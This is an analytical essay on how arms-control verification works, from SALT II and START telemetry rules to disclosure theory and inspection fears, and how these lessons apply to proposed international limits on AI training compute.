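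The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 kept this compromise. Article XV(3) barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and an agreed understanding applied this ban to missile tests. Neither side could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information, such as through the use of telemetry encryption". But the prohibition applied only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty", so each side could lawfully encrypt all other telemetry.

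Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, thought this was worthless. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he recalls a "Catch 22" in which the Soviets promised not to encrypt data that the treaty's provisions covered, and then kept what the US wanted out of the provisions. Rowny had decided by the end of 1978 that he couldn't support the treaty, and his account goes too far. SALT II did limit launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads, and hiding the data needed to check those limits would have violated it. But Rowny was right that the rule protected only the data needed to check the treaty's limits, so guidance data, for instance, could stay secret.

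Accounts also conflict on whether the US ever proposed a total ban on encryption. The Washington Post wrote in 1986 that it had not, mainly because negotiators argued that the Soviets would never accept one. Rowny recalls the American position as "No encryption, period", and Burt (1979) reported in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* that negotiators had tried to get a ban on such encoding in the autumn of 1978. The July 1977 minutes show that officials decided to push for a total ban, but not that anyone formally proposed it in Geneva.

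### How the secret came out anyway

On 21 December 1978, while Vance and Gromyko were meeting, the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from another SS-18 test. In January the US warned Moscow that the new provision would ban encryption like this. Officials admitted to Burt that the provision didn't seem to specify which information was necessary for verification, and some feared that Moscow would use the gap to withhold key data about new missiles. Others thought Turner had exaggerated how much the telemetry mattered.

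After at least one more encrypted SS-18 test in April 1979, the Soviets accepted a more precise reading, under which they would not encrypt data from the reentry vehicle of a new or modified missile. American officials said they didn't care about older missiles like the SS-18. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how anyone could be sure a missile was old if some of the data were in code. The officials replied that American listening devices and satellites could still recognise a familiar test. In answering the objection, they also told Soviet readers of the Washington Post something about what American intelligence could detect.

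The US wanted to hide its methods from Moscow, but it also had to persuade the Senate that the treaty was verifiable, and that argument took place partly in the press. By April 1979 a Soviet analyst could read in Aviation Week that the Americans relied on fuel-flow data to estimate throw-weight. The same article mentioned a secret way of measuring a missile's accuracy without telemetry. The analyst couldn't take such stories at face value, since some may have been exaggerated or planted, but US negotiators had been forbidden to give even hints like these.

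One reported Soviet reaction shows why the NSA had been so cautious. Robinson's sources described a "tape bucket", a capsule that would carry recorded telemetry back to earth by parachute, leaving no broadcast to intercept. An American weapons expert told him that the Soviets had worked on it ever since they discovered how much the US depended on intercepted telemetry. This account of Soviet motives comes from one anonymous man, but the White House had taken the method seriously enough to include encapsulation in its proposed ban two years earlier, and the final wording named encryption only as an example of denying telemetry.

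### Why encryption rose around 1981

The Senate never voted on SALT II. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked senators in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each said they would observe it as long as the other did. Reagan adopted a similar policy in May 1982, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

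The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more of its telemetry from about 1981, and the US protested with growing force. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the talks, linked the increase to the US making clear that it would not ratify the treaty but merely avoid undercutting it, though he called this his "subjective view". The dates roughly fit, but no Soviet document in the public record discussed here confirms it.

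The Reagan administration called the encryption a serious violation. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, an advocacy paper from the mid-1980s, also treated it as a breach of the earlier agreements. The Soviets insisted that they were encrypting only what SALT II allowed. The encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, which the US considered a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. An effort to hide an illegal missile could explain the heavy encryption on the SS-25, but not the original increase in encryption, because the first SS-25 tests came only in early 1983. Ordinary military secrecy may also have played a part, since the US Air Force had wanted to encrypt its tests for its own reasons a decade earlier.

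Because the rule depended on whether encryption impeded verification, outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right. American officials conceded in 1979, and again under Reagan, that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call". To prove that a particular channel was necessary for verification, the US would have had to explain how it used the channel and why its other sources couldn't replace it.

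The quarrel over the SS-25 itself had the same difficulty. The Soviets described it as a permitted update of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The US government put its throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. For both complaints together to bring the difference down to 5 percent, each American estimate would have to be wrong by about 18 percent, in opposite directions:

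1.5 × (1 − 0.18) / (1 + 0.18) ≈ 1.05.

Such errors seem large, but an outsider couldn't rule them out without knowing how the US made its estimates, which the US kept secret. The Soviets could have settled the matter by publishing the two throw-weights with evidence, but they kept those secret too. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the US would no longer be bound by SALT limits, citing Soviet violations.

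### Open telemetry under START

START, the treaty the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, largely abandoned the standard of whether encryption impeded verification. It required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests and banned encrypting or encapsulating it, with limited exceptions. After a test, the testing side also gave the other a recording of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret it, such as which signal stood for which measurement.

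This solved the verifier's problem. The US no longer had to explain why it wanted fuel flow data, because it received that along with everything else. If the other side encrypted a channel without permission, the US could protest without saying whether it had ever used that channel. It also didn't have to reveal how good its listening posts were, since the other side supplied complete recordings even when American antennas had picked up only part of the signal. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, got the same benefits.

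A general duty to disclose telemetry spares the verifier from revealing what it wants to know, but makes the tester reveal more than the treaty needs. Suppose that 5 of a missile's 50 channels would be enough to check every limit in a treaty. Under an ideal version of the SALT II rule, the tester reveals those 5 and encrypts the other 45. Under a general duty to disclose, it reveals all 50 unless an exception applies, including measurements of properties that the treaty doesn't limit. This was easier to accept in START because each side was both tester and verifier. An agreement in which only one party has secrets worth protecting would be harder to balance.

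A zero-knowledge proof could in principle protect both sides. The tester would commit to all its measurements and then prove only that the throw-weight had changed by less than 5 percent. The treaty would specify what to prove, so the verifier wouldn't have to reveal which channels it could read or what it did with them. But the measurements would come from the tester's own instruments, and the tester could invent them. With open telemetry, the other side can check the data against its radar tracks of the same flight. That check would be harder if nobody outside the tester's laboratories ever saw the data.

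AI developers would face a similar choice about their records. If an agreement let a developer delete any log unless the deletion impeded verification, a verifier that complained about missing records of chip temperatures would reveal that it could infer something from them. Designs in which a network device hashes all traffic are closer to START, because they preserve evidence of all of it without requiring the verifier to say what it needs. They require less of the prover than START did, since the prover hands over hashes instead of the data.

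### From five tests a year to none

New START, which the US and Russia signed in 2010, limited the number of deployed missiles and warheads but not new types of missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, extensive telemetry sharing was therefore no longer necessary. The treaty kept a small exchange, covering up to five tests per side each year, to promote openness.

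Each side chose which of its own tests to share data from. A side that flew ten missiles in a year, including two of a new design, could share data from five of the others and reveal nothing about the new design. A random choice of five would have had a 78 percent chance of including at least one of the two. The weak rule made sense for this treaty because neither side needed the data to check a limit, but it would be a poor model for an agreement that did need the data for that purpose.

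Even this exchange ended in 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that February and stopped sending telemetry, notifications and other data, and the US responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Russian news agency TASS reports that in June the two governments agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches. They still did not share telemetry from those launches.

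New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, though this alone would not have revived the exchange of telemetry. Donald Trump declined and said he wanted wider talks that included China (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep discussing a successor. The treaty no longer obliges either side to share telemetry or leave it unencrypted, so each has to rely on what it can intercept and decipher. NTI, a US nuclear security group, warns that the loss of shared information makes worst-case planning more likely.

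## What silence and refusal reveal when proof is possible

The Soviet Union's silence about the SS-25's throw-weight proved little, because militaries routinely keep such figures secret. If the Soviet Union could have proved its compliance without revealing anything else, other governments would have had more reason to ask why it didn't.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both studied a seller who knows how good a product is and can decide how much to tell buyers. Their result, now known as the unraveling argument, is that under certain conditions every seller except the worst will tell the truth, so buyers can infer that a silent seller is the worst.

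### Four developers and a free proof

Suppose four AI developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Observers know the four scores but not which developer has which. Any developer can prove its score for free, and each wants observers to rate its safety as highly as possible. Observers assign each silent developer the average score of all those still silent.

| Round | Scores of those still silent | Average that observers assign | Who gains most by proving its score |
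|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | The developer with 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer with 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | The developer with 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The rounds don't have to take any time, since a developer that can follow the reasoning will skip to the end.

Milgrom's proof uses averages instead of rounds. Each developer can guarantee itself its true score by proving it, so none will accept less. Observers who reason correctly are right on average, so the scores they assign must average 2.5, the same as the true scores. Since no developer gets less than its true score and the two averages are equal, none can get more.

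The argument also applies to vague claims. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold 100 apples and says it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Similarly, suppose a regulator prefers small training runs and a developer chooses to prove that its run used fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator may conclude that the developer couldn't prove it used fewer than 10^25. A loose ceiling therefore hides the actual number much better if a treaty sets it than if the developer picks it.

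### Where the argument breaks down

Unraveling requires that developers can't lie, that proof is free, that observers know the developer has the evidence, and that everyone agrees which scores are better. It also requires observers to treat silence with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". A sound proof system prevents lying, but each of the other conditions can fail.

If proof costs the equivalent of 0.6 points, the developer with a score of 2 would end up with 1.4 by proving it, so it prefers to stay silent and be judged at 1.5, the average of its score and the worst developer's. But this outcome depends on what observers expect. If they already assume that any silent developer has a 1, the developer with a 2 does better by paying for the proof. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show more generally that a cost doesn't always stop unraveling. Where several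 outcomes are possible, they favour the one in which observers judge silence most favourably, assuming that the silent party can offer a reasonable explanation for its silence.

Even a tiny cost can matter when neighbouring scores differ only slightly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies evidence that goes out of date. The older the evidence is, the less another day matters, so only holders of fresh evidence pay to certify its date. A developer that stops renewing an attestation may therefore be hiding only that its test is old.

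An exception arises when observers don't know whether a developer has any evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is the classic source for it. Suppose four more developers have never run the safety test, can't prove that they haven't, and would also score 2.5 on average. If the developers with 1 and 2 stay silent too, the six silent developers average (4 × 2.5 + 1 + 2)/6, or about 2.2. The developer with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, while those with 3 and 4 still disclose. If only one developer were untested, the silent developers would average about 1.8, so the developer with a 2 would prove its score.

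This excuse is more plausible for capability tests than for compute, since nobody trains a frontier model without records of the run. What silence reveals also depends on the format of the evidence. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common format for digital credentials hides the claims a person withholds but reveals how many there are. If an evaluator put ten test results into such a credential and the developer showed three, observers would know that the developer was withholding seven. The format proposed in the paper also hides the number, which protects the developer and makes its silence easier to excuse.

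Audiences may also want opposite things. Suppose the scores from 1 to 4 now measure compute. A high score deters a rival looking for weakness, but a regulator looking for restraint prefers a low one. If a developer doesn't know which audience will matter, disclosing a 1 or a 4 could turn out very well or very badly. Developers at both extremes can avoid that risk by staying silent, since observers then assign them 2.5.

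*Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that some firms stay silent for this reason, provided they are risk-averse. A risk-neutral firm would consider only its average payoff, and unraveling could start again. The researchers' own summary, *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), adds that firms in the middle disclose while those at the extremes stay silent. A regulator and a rival can both read an AI developer's public proof. If the developer loses with one what it gains with the other, it has little reason to disclose anything.

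Real audiences also seem less suspicious than the theory requires. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports a field experiment in which employers were sent 12,301 job applications that differed in what they disclosed about the applicant's degree result. The results did not support the theory. The blog summary cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. Intelligence analysts are probably more suspicious than employers or diners, but a strong developer might still stay silent because it expects others to assume the best.

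### When better proofs make refusal look worse

When proving compute in zero knowledge was estimated in 2025 to cost 500,000 times as much as the training run, a developer's failure to do it revealed nothing. If the proof cost only 2 to 10 percent as much as the run, that failure would be harder to excuse. In the four-developer example, lowering the cost of proof from 0.6 to 0.4 points leads the developer with a 2 to disclose, because it now gets 1.6 by disclosing and only 1.5 by staying silent. The worst developer then drops from 1.5 to 1, although it has changed nothing itself. An invention that makes proof cheap and private can therefore force developers to disclose, including those that never wanted the invention.

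Privacy has the same effect as a lower price. Suppose 20 percent of developers break a compute limit, and all of them refuse a check. If 60 percent of compliant developers also refuse, because the check would expose their secrets, a refusal means a 29 percent chance of a violation:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.29.

If a zero-knowledge proof persuades all but 5 percent of the compliant developers to accept, the chance rises to 83 percent.

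In 2026, advocates of AI verification argued that if a check demonstrably reveals nothing that a company or government has a legitimate reason to withhold, refusing it is a confession. They explicitly limited the argument to institutions, because people have a right to privacy. For checks that nobody can yet carry out, they argued that the telltale sign would be refusing to help build them.

Its best example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Exchanges had said that they couldn't prove they held their customers' money without exposing private data. Cryptographers developed a proof that avoided this, and Kraken, a competitor, adopted it. FTX didn't, and when it collapsed in 2022, it had spent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. But one bankrupt exchange can't show how reliably the lack of a proof indicates missing money. Measuring that would require counting the solvent exchanges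 that didn't publish a proof either.

Contrary to the argument, a state that refuses a zero-knowledge inspection of a warhead is also not necessarily admitting that the warhead is a decoy. In the Princeton design, an honest state has a reason to hesitate, because presenting the wrong container by mistake could show inspectors how two secret objects differ.

The strongest reply is that the verdict itself may be what a developer needs to keep secret. Dye counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and a single "yes" can do that. Bertomeu and colleagues distinguish the cost of verifying a disclosure from the harm that competitors or regulators can do with its content. Cryptography can make verification cheaper, but it doesn't stop a competitor from acting on the answer. The developer in the earlier example, with a secret breakthrough in training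 efficiency, complies easily but still has a good reason to refuse to prove it. If 40 percent of compliant developers refuse for such reasons, a refusal means only a 38 percent chance of a violation.

How much a refusal proves depends on the claim. If the limit is 10^28 operations and nobody expects a legitimate run to come near it, rivals learn almost nothing from proof of compliance, so a compliant developer has little reason to refuse. If the limit is 10^25, a developer that refuses could be breaking the limit or hiding an unusually efficient method, and a rival that knows something about the developer's chips may be able to tell which.

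A developer might also refuse a harmless check because of the checks that could follow. If it proves in March that it has no large run under way and declines to prove it again in June, everyone will assume that a run has started.

### Giving the same answer every time

Governments have long dealt with this problem by refusing to answer even when the answer is harmless. In the 1970s a journalist asked the CIA for records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Admitting that it had records would have officially acknowledged a secret project. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested". Americans still call this a Glomar response.

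The US military similarly refuses to confirm or deny where its nuclear weapons are. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires this answer "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious". Suppose two ships in a fleet of ten carry nuclear weapons. If the Navy denied that the other eight were armed, its silence about the remaining two would identify them. If it gives the same answer for all ten, an observer who knows only that two are armed still has to assign each ship a 20 percent chance. The auditor that decides which database queries to refuse without looking at the data relies on the same principle.

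The policy fails if officials make exceptions that depend on the truth. The Pentagon's guidance lets the commander at the scene of an accident confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons to prevent widespread alarm. This is sensible, but if commanders deny it after several harmless accidents, the public will draw its own conclusion when one of them says nothing. (If the public may be in danger, the commander has to confirm it.)

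Silence also fails when the audience insists on an explicit answer. After David Lange became prime minister in 1984, New Zealand admitted only ships that had confirmed they were neither nuclear-armed nor nuclear-powered. This in effect banned the whole US Navy, as the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* explains. The US tested the ban with the USS Buchanan, an ageing destroyer unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons. New Zealand turned it away in February 1985, and within days Washington cut visible military and intelligence ties, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*.

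The next US warship, the USS Sampson, came in 2016. The standoff ended because New Zealand's government was willing to judge for itself. The US still hadn't confirmed anything, but Prime Minister John Key said he was confident that the ship was neither nuclear-armed nor nuclear-powered (The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Accepts First U.S. Warship in Thirty Years*).

A policy of always refusing to answer also keeps its user from benefiting when the true answer is favorable. In a document published by the Nautilus Institute (1999), Pentagon officials considered basing an aircraft carrier without nuclear weapons in Japan. They objected that under this kind of policy the US could not "take advantage of the fact" that the carrier had none, and that other countries might make similar demands.

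Other official statements can undercut the policy too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy* describes an order that forbade sailors to say that US warships carry no nuclear weapons. The same order stated that US policy was not to deploy them there. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, ask whether the Navy should change what it says now that the US plans to put a nuclear cruise missile back at sea. If the Navy stops saying that it doesn't deploy such weapons, everyone will notice, though they won't learn which ships have them.

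A single AI developer could adopt the same policy for all its training runs if it started before it had anything to hide. Several developers would find it harder to keep to a common policy, because nobody commands them all as the Navy commands its ships. The developer with the best score would gain by proving it, which would lower observers' opinion of the others and start the unraveling.

### Making everyone report

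If a law requires every developer to prove the same claim on the same dates, the act of reporting reveals nothing, but the verdicts are still informative. Grossman's result implies that such laws are unnecessary where unraveling works, because sellers would disclose anyway. They matter where cost, ignorance or mixed audiences could otherwise explain a developer's silence.

Like the scheduled reports described earlier, these have to come even from developers with nothing notable to report. The law also has to require the test itself. Take the eight developers from the earlier example, half of them untested, and suppose they care only about what observers think. When disclosure is voluntary, an untested developer gets 2.2 by staying silent. If it runs the test, it can hide a 1 or a 2 and publish a 3 or a 4, so it expects about 2.8. If the law makes developers publish every result, silence means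 only that a developer hasn't run the test, and observers assign it 2.5. Running the test also gives 2.5 on average, so any cost is a reason not to run it, and a law that requires only publication could lead to fewer safety results.

Voluntary proofs can also make silence informative again. Suppose every developer must prove that its runs stayed under 10^27 operations, and one also proves that it stayed under 10^26. The regulator will wonder why the others haven't done the same, as with the box of apples. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the basic claim and forbid tighter ones. Developers with good results would object, and a regulator that wants to see those results might too.

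Compulsory reporting makes the remaining refusals more revealing. A state that declines a voluntary check can point to others that have done the same, but one that withholds a required report is breaking the agreement, so observers will suspect that it has something worse to hide. A state with an innocent reason to keep a site out of the reports needs to negotiate an exemption before it signs, when nobody can connect the request with a particular training run.

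## Why states fear the monitoring that agreements need

A state that is honest about its weapons may still refuse inspectors, because their findings could show an enemy where to strike. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this fear is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms. A deal needs enough monitoring for each side to trust that the other is complying. But if the monitoring also reveals military weaknesses, the side that learns of them may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to create that trust would also reveal too much.

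### Two conditions for a deal

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. Each year, State A either makes State B an offer or takes some costly action against it, such as going to war, supporting a coup or building up A's own arms. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. It can then try to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, A has to offer it more from then on. In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers more than it otherwise would.

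The deal holds only if B expects to lose more by getting caught than it could gain by cheating. A must also prefer the deal to a war in which it could use what it learned from monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the whole future of the dispute is worth 100 points, and both sides value each year 10 percent less than the one before. B loses 3 points by trying to arm, and the attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, a war would be worth 70 points to B.

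| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 55 | 30 | B would cheat |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 60 | 25 | A deal can hold |
| Full inspections | 95% | 75 | 10 | A would attack |

With satellites only, A can offer B at most 45 points, since A could get 55 from a war. From the next year on, keeping that deal is worth 40.5 points to B and cheating is worth 42.4, so B cheats.

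Full inspections would catch nearly all cheating, but no deal would hold under them. B would need at least 38.7 of the 100 points, or it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. That leaves at most 61.3 for A, which could get 75 by attacking. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out. Limited inspections leave a narrow range of deals that would hold. If B gets between 39.1 and 40 points, neither side gains by breaking the deal.

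If monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also point out in their appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a war. B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

### Saddam Hussein and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The inspections lasted until 16 December 1998, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. In 2003 the US invaded, largely because it wrongly believed Iraq still had such weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had essentially lost its capability in 1991. Saddam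 wanted to rebuild it, but only after the UN lifted its sanctions.

Iraq had a great deal to gain by proving that it was disarmed, yet it repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think it did so because Saddam feared for his life. The US was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security.

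The pattern of obstruction is good evidence for this account. Almost every blocked visit involved a palace or that security office. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior US officials mostly took the refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

The US needed inspectors because Iraq had fooled US intelligence before. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. The truth came out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

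A better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped the Iranian army. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam in prison, talked with him about the inspectors on 11 June 2004. According to Piro's summary, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, Saddam "was more concerned about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses and vulnerabilities" than about what the US might do if he kept the inspectors out. The Survey Group's report also has a section headed "WMD Possession—Real or Imagined—Acts as a Deterrent".

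Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation and say that no evidence supports it. That is too strong, because Saddam's own words are some evidence for it, but they are ambiguous. The weakness he wanted to hide could have been his lack of chemical weapons or the location of his bases. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) gives the second version, in which he feared that Iran would learn from the inspectors where to strike. He was also speaking as a prisoner with a reputation to defend. And Iraq's government declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, which makes it less likely that he was trying to keep Iran guessing.

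The two explanations may apply to different periods. The blocked visits and the tapes concern inspections in the 1990s, while Saddam's remark to Piro was about why he didn't let inspectors return after 1998. Iraqi officials may also have feared punishment for admitting how much they had hidden earlier.

Iraq had also made proof harder for itself. Battle (2009), in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*, notes that Saddam considered it a mistake to have destroyed some of the weapons without UN supervision. He agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return, but their results were ambiguous. An article on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, describes the view that the US went to war because nobody could remove its uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have removed it, since the Survey Group later did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in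 an occupied country with many of the former leaders in custody, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power.

### Empty stores and mobile missiles

The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one.

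Limits on armies and air forces needed inspectors, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. The Allies had shown that inspections could work by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. France insisted on them. Britain refused because, according to Cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933, some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The Admiralty considered this acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and an inspection would have shown France how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise.

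During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972, in the SALT I treaty. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think changes in the missiles mattered more. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. By 1970, the military missiles stood in underground silos and were easy to tell apart from space rockets. Better satellites and more recognizable missiles both reduced the need for inspectors.

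Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The US first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. It settled for closely monitoring one missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Inspectors also had a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the two missiles had an identical first stage.

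Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments came to see the inspections as less dangerous. Soviet leaders, for example, decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than real military secrets. But Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, and he might have wanted a treaty for other reasons and then played down the risks.

The theory is difficult to test because it predicts what governments will do from how dangerous they think inspections are, and a government that dislikes a deal can always claim that inspections are dangerous. Private records such as the Cabinet minutes and Saddam's tapes are therefore much better evidence than public statements. The theory would be doubtful if states often accepted inspections that they privately thought would expose them to attack, or rejected deals that satellites could verify.

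A lasting agreement that nobody could check would also count against Coe and Vaynman's argument. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, but it isn't a counterexample, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending fear of inspections caused.

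### Where data centres fit

To find which technologies make this problem worst, Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

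| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall in it, and talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. But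 only five of the technologies are in the dead zone, and some are so recent that states have had little time to negotiate.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too, and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. An inspector would have to look inside a system to learn its purpose, and would learn about many other systems in the process. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how to behave instead of what to possess, even though violations would then be discovered only after the damage is done.

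Their forecast is about military uses of AI, whereas a limit on training compute applies to any large run, so nobody has to establish the run's purpose. Data centres are also big, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls data centres and chips the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint. These differences would move a compute limit towards the top right corner of the table, with warships and aircraft. It wouldn't fit there perfectly, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. It stays on the right-hand side because the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

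Whether a compute limit needs inspectors at all depends on how low it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one analysis that found outsiders could detect a secret facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, such a facility could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25

operations in 90 days. It would need about eight years to reach 10^27. If the analysis is right, states could enforce a limit of 10^27 largely with their own intelligence, as they did with battleships, but a limit of 10^25 might require access to each other's sites. *How to Catch a GPU* considers one study enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but the study doesn't establish how small a facility would have to be to escape notice. Researchers have also done too little work on active concealment. A cheat could also spread a run over several smaller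 facilities.

AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, finds that past treaties set stricter verification for more dangerous weapons, but only up to a point. For AI, it suggests using a larger number of mild measures rather than more intrusive inspections.

### Daley's feedback loop

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) doubted that better technology would always solve the problem, even if it let monitors learn more from less access. Daley applied the argument to AI in August 2026. His test case is an agreement under which the US and China must declare in advance every training run above some size. An AI system that spots undeclared runs in the monitoring data can also use that data to work out how reliable the other side's chips are, or when its next model is due.

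The side that provides the data knows this, so it provides less. The monitor is then less sure that the provider is complying, so it improves its analysis or asks for more access. Either step makes the provider even more cautious. Daley argues that a stronger monitor can therefore make an agreement less likely.

In the numerical example, suppose better analysis raises the detection rate of limited inspections from 60 to 75 percent, but also raises the value of war to A from 60 to 63 points. A can get at most 61.3 points from a deal, so the deal that held before now fails. But if better analysis raised the detection rate of satellite pictures from 20 to 45 percent without helping A fight, the two states could have a deal with no inspectors.

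So far, the historical evidence supports the hopeful version. Coe and Vaynman note that most arms control agreements date from the later twentieth century, and they suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping helped. But satellites can photograph a state without its cooperation, so Daley's loop is most likely to appear in agreements that depend on logs and reports from inside data centres, which a state can refuse to hand over. The mechanism is plausible, but Daley gives no example of a negotiation that failed this way.

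Domestic politics can also drive the loop, because no measurement determines how much certainty is enough. In 1963, that question was behind the dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 percent chance. Neither number could have satisfied someone who wanted near certainty. The 1963 treaty didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

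Opponents of a nuclear test ban also pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley expects the same argument over compute limits, with opponents presenting every conceivable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. He wants both sides to test such methods together before negotiating positions harden, with a trusted panel examining the sensitive ones. A similar group of scientists took two decades to prepare the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

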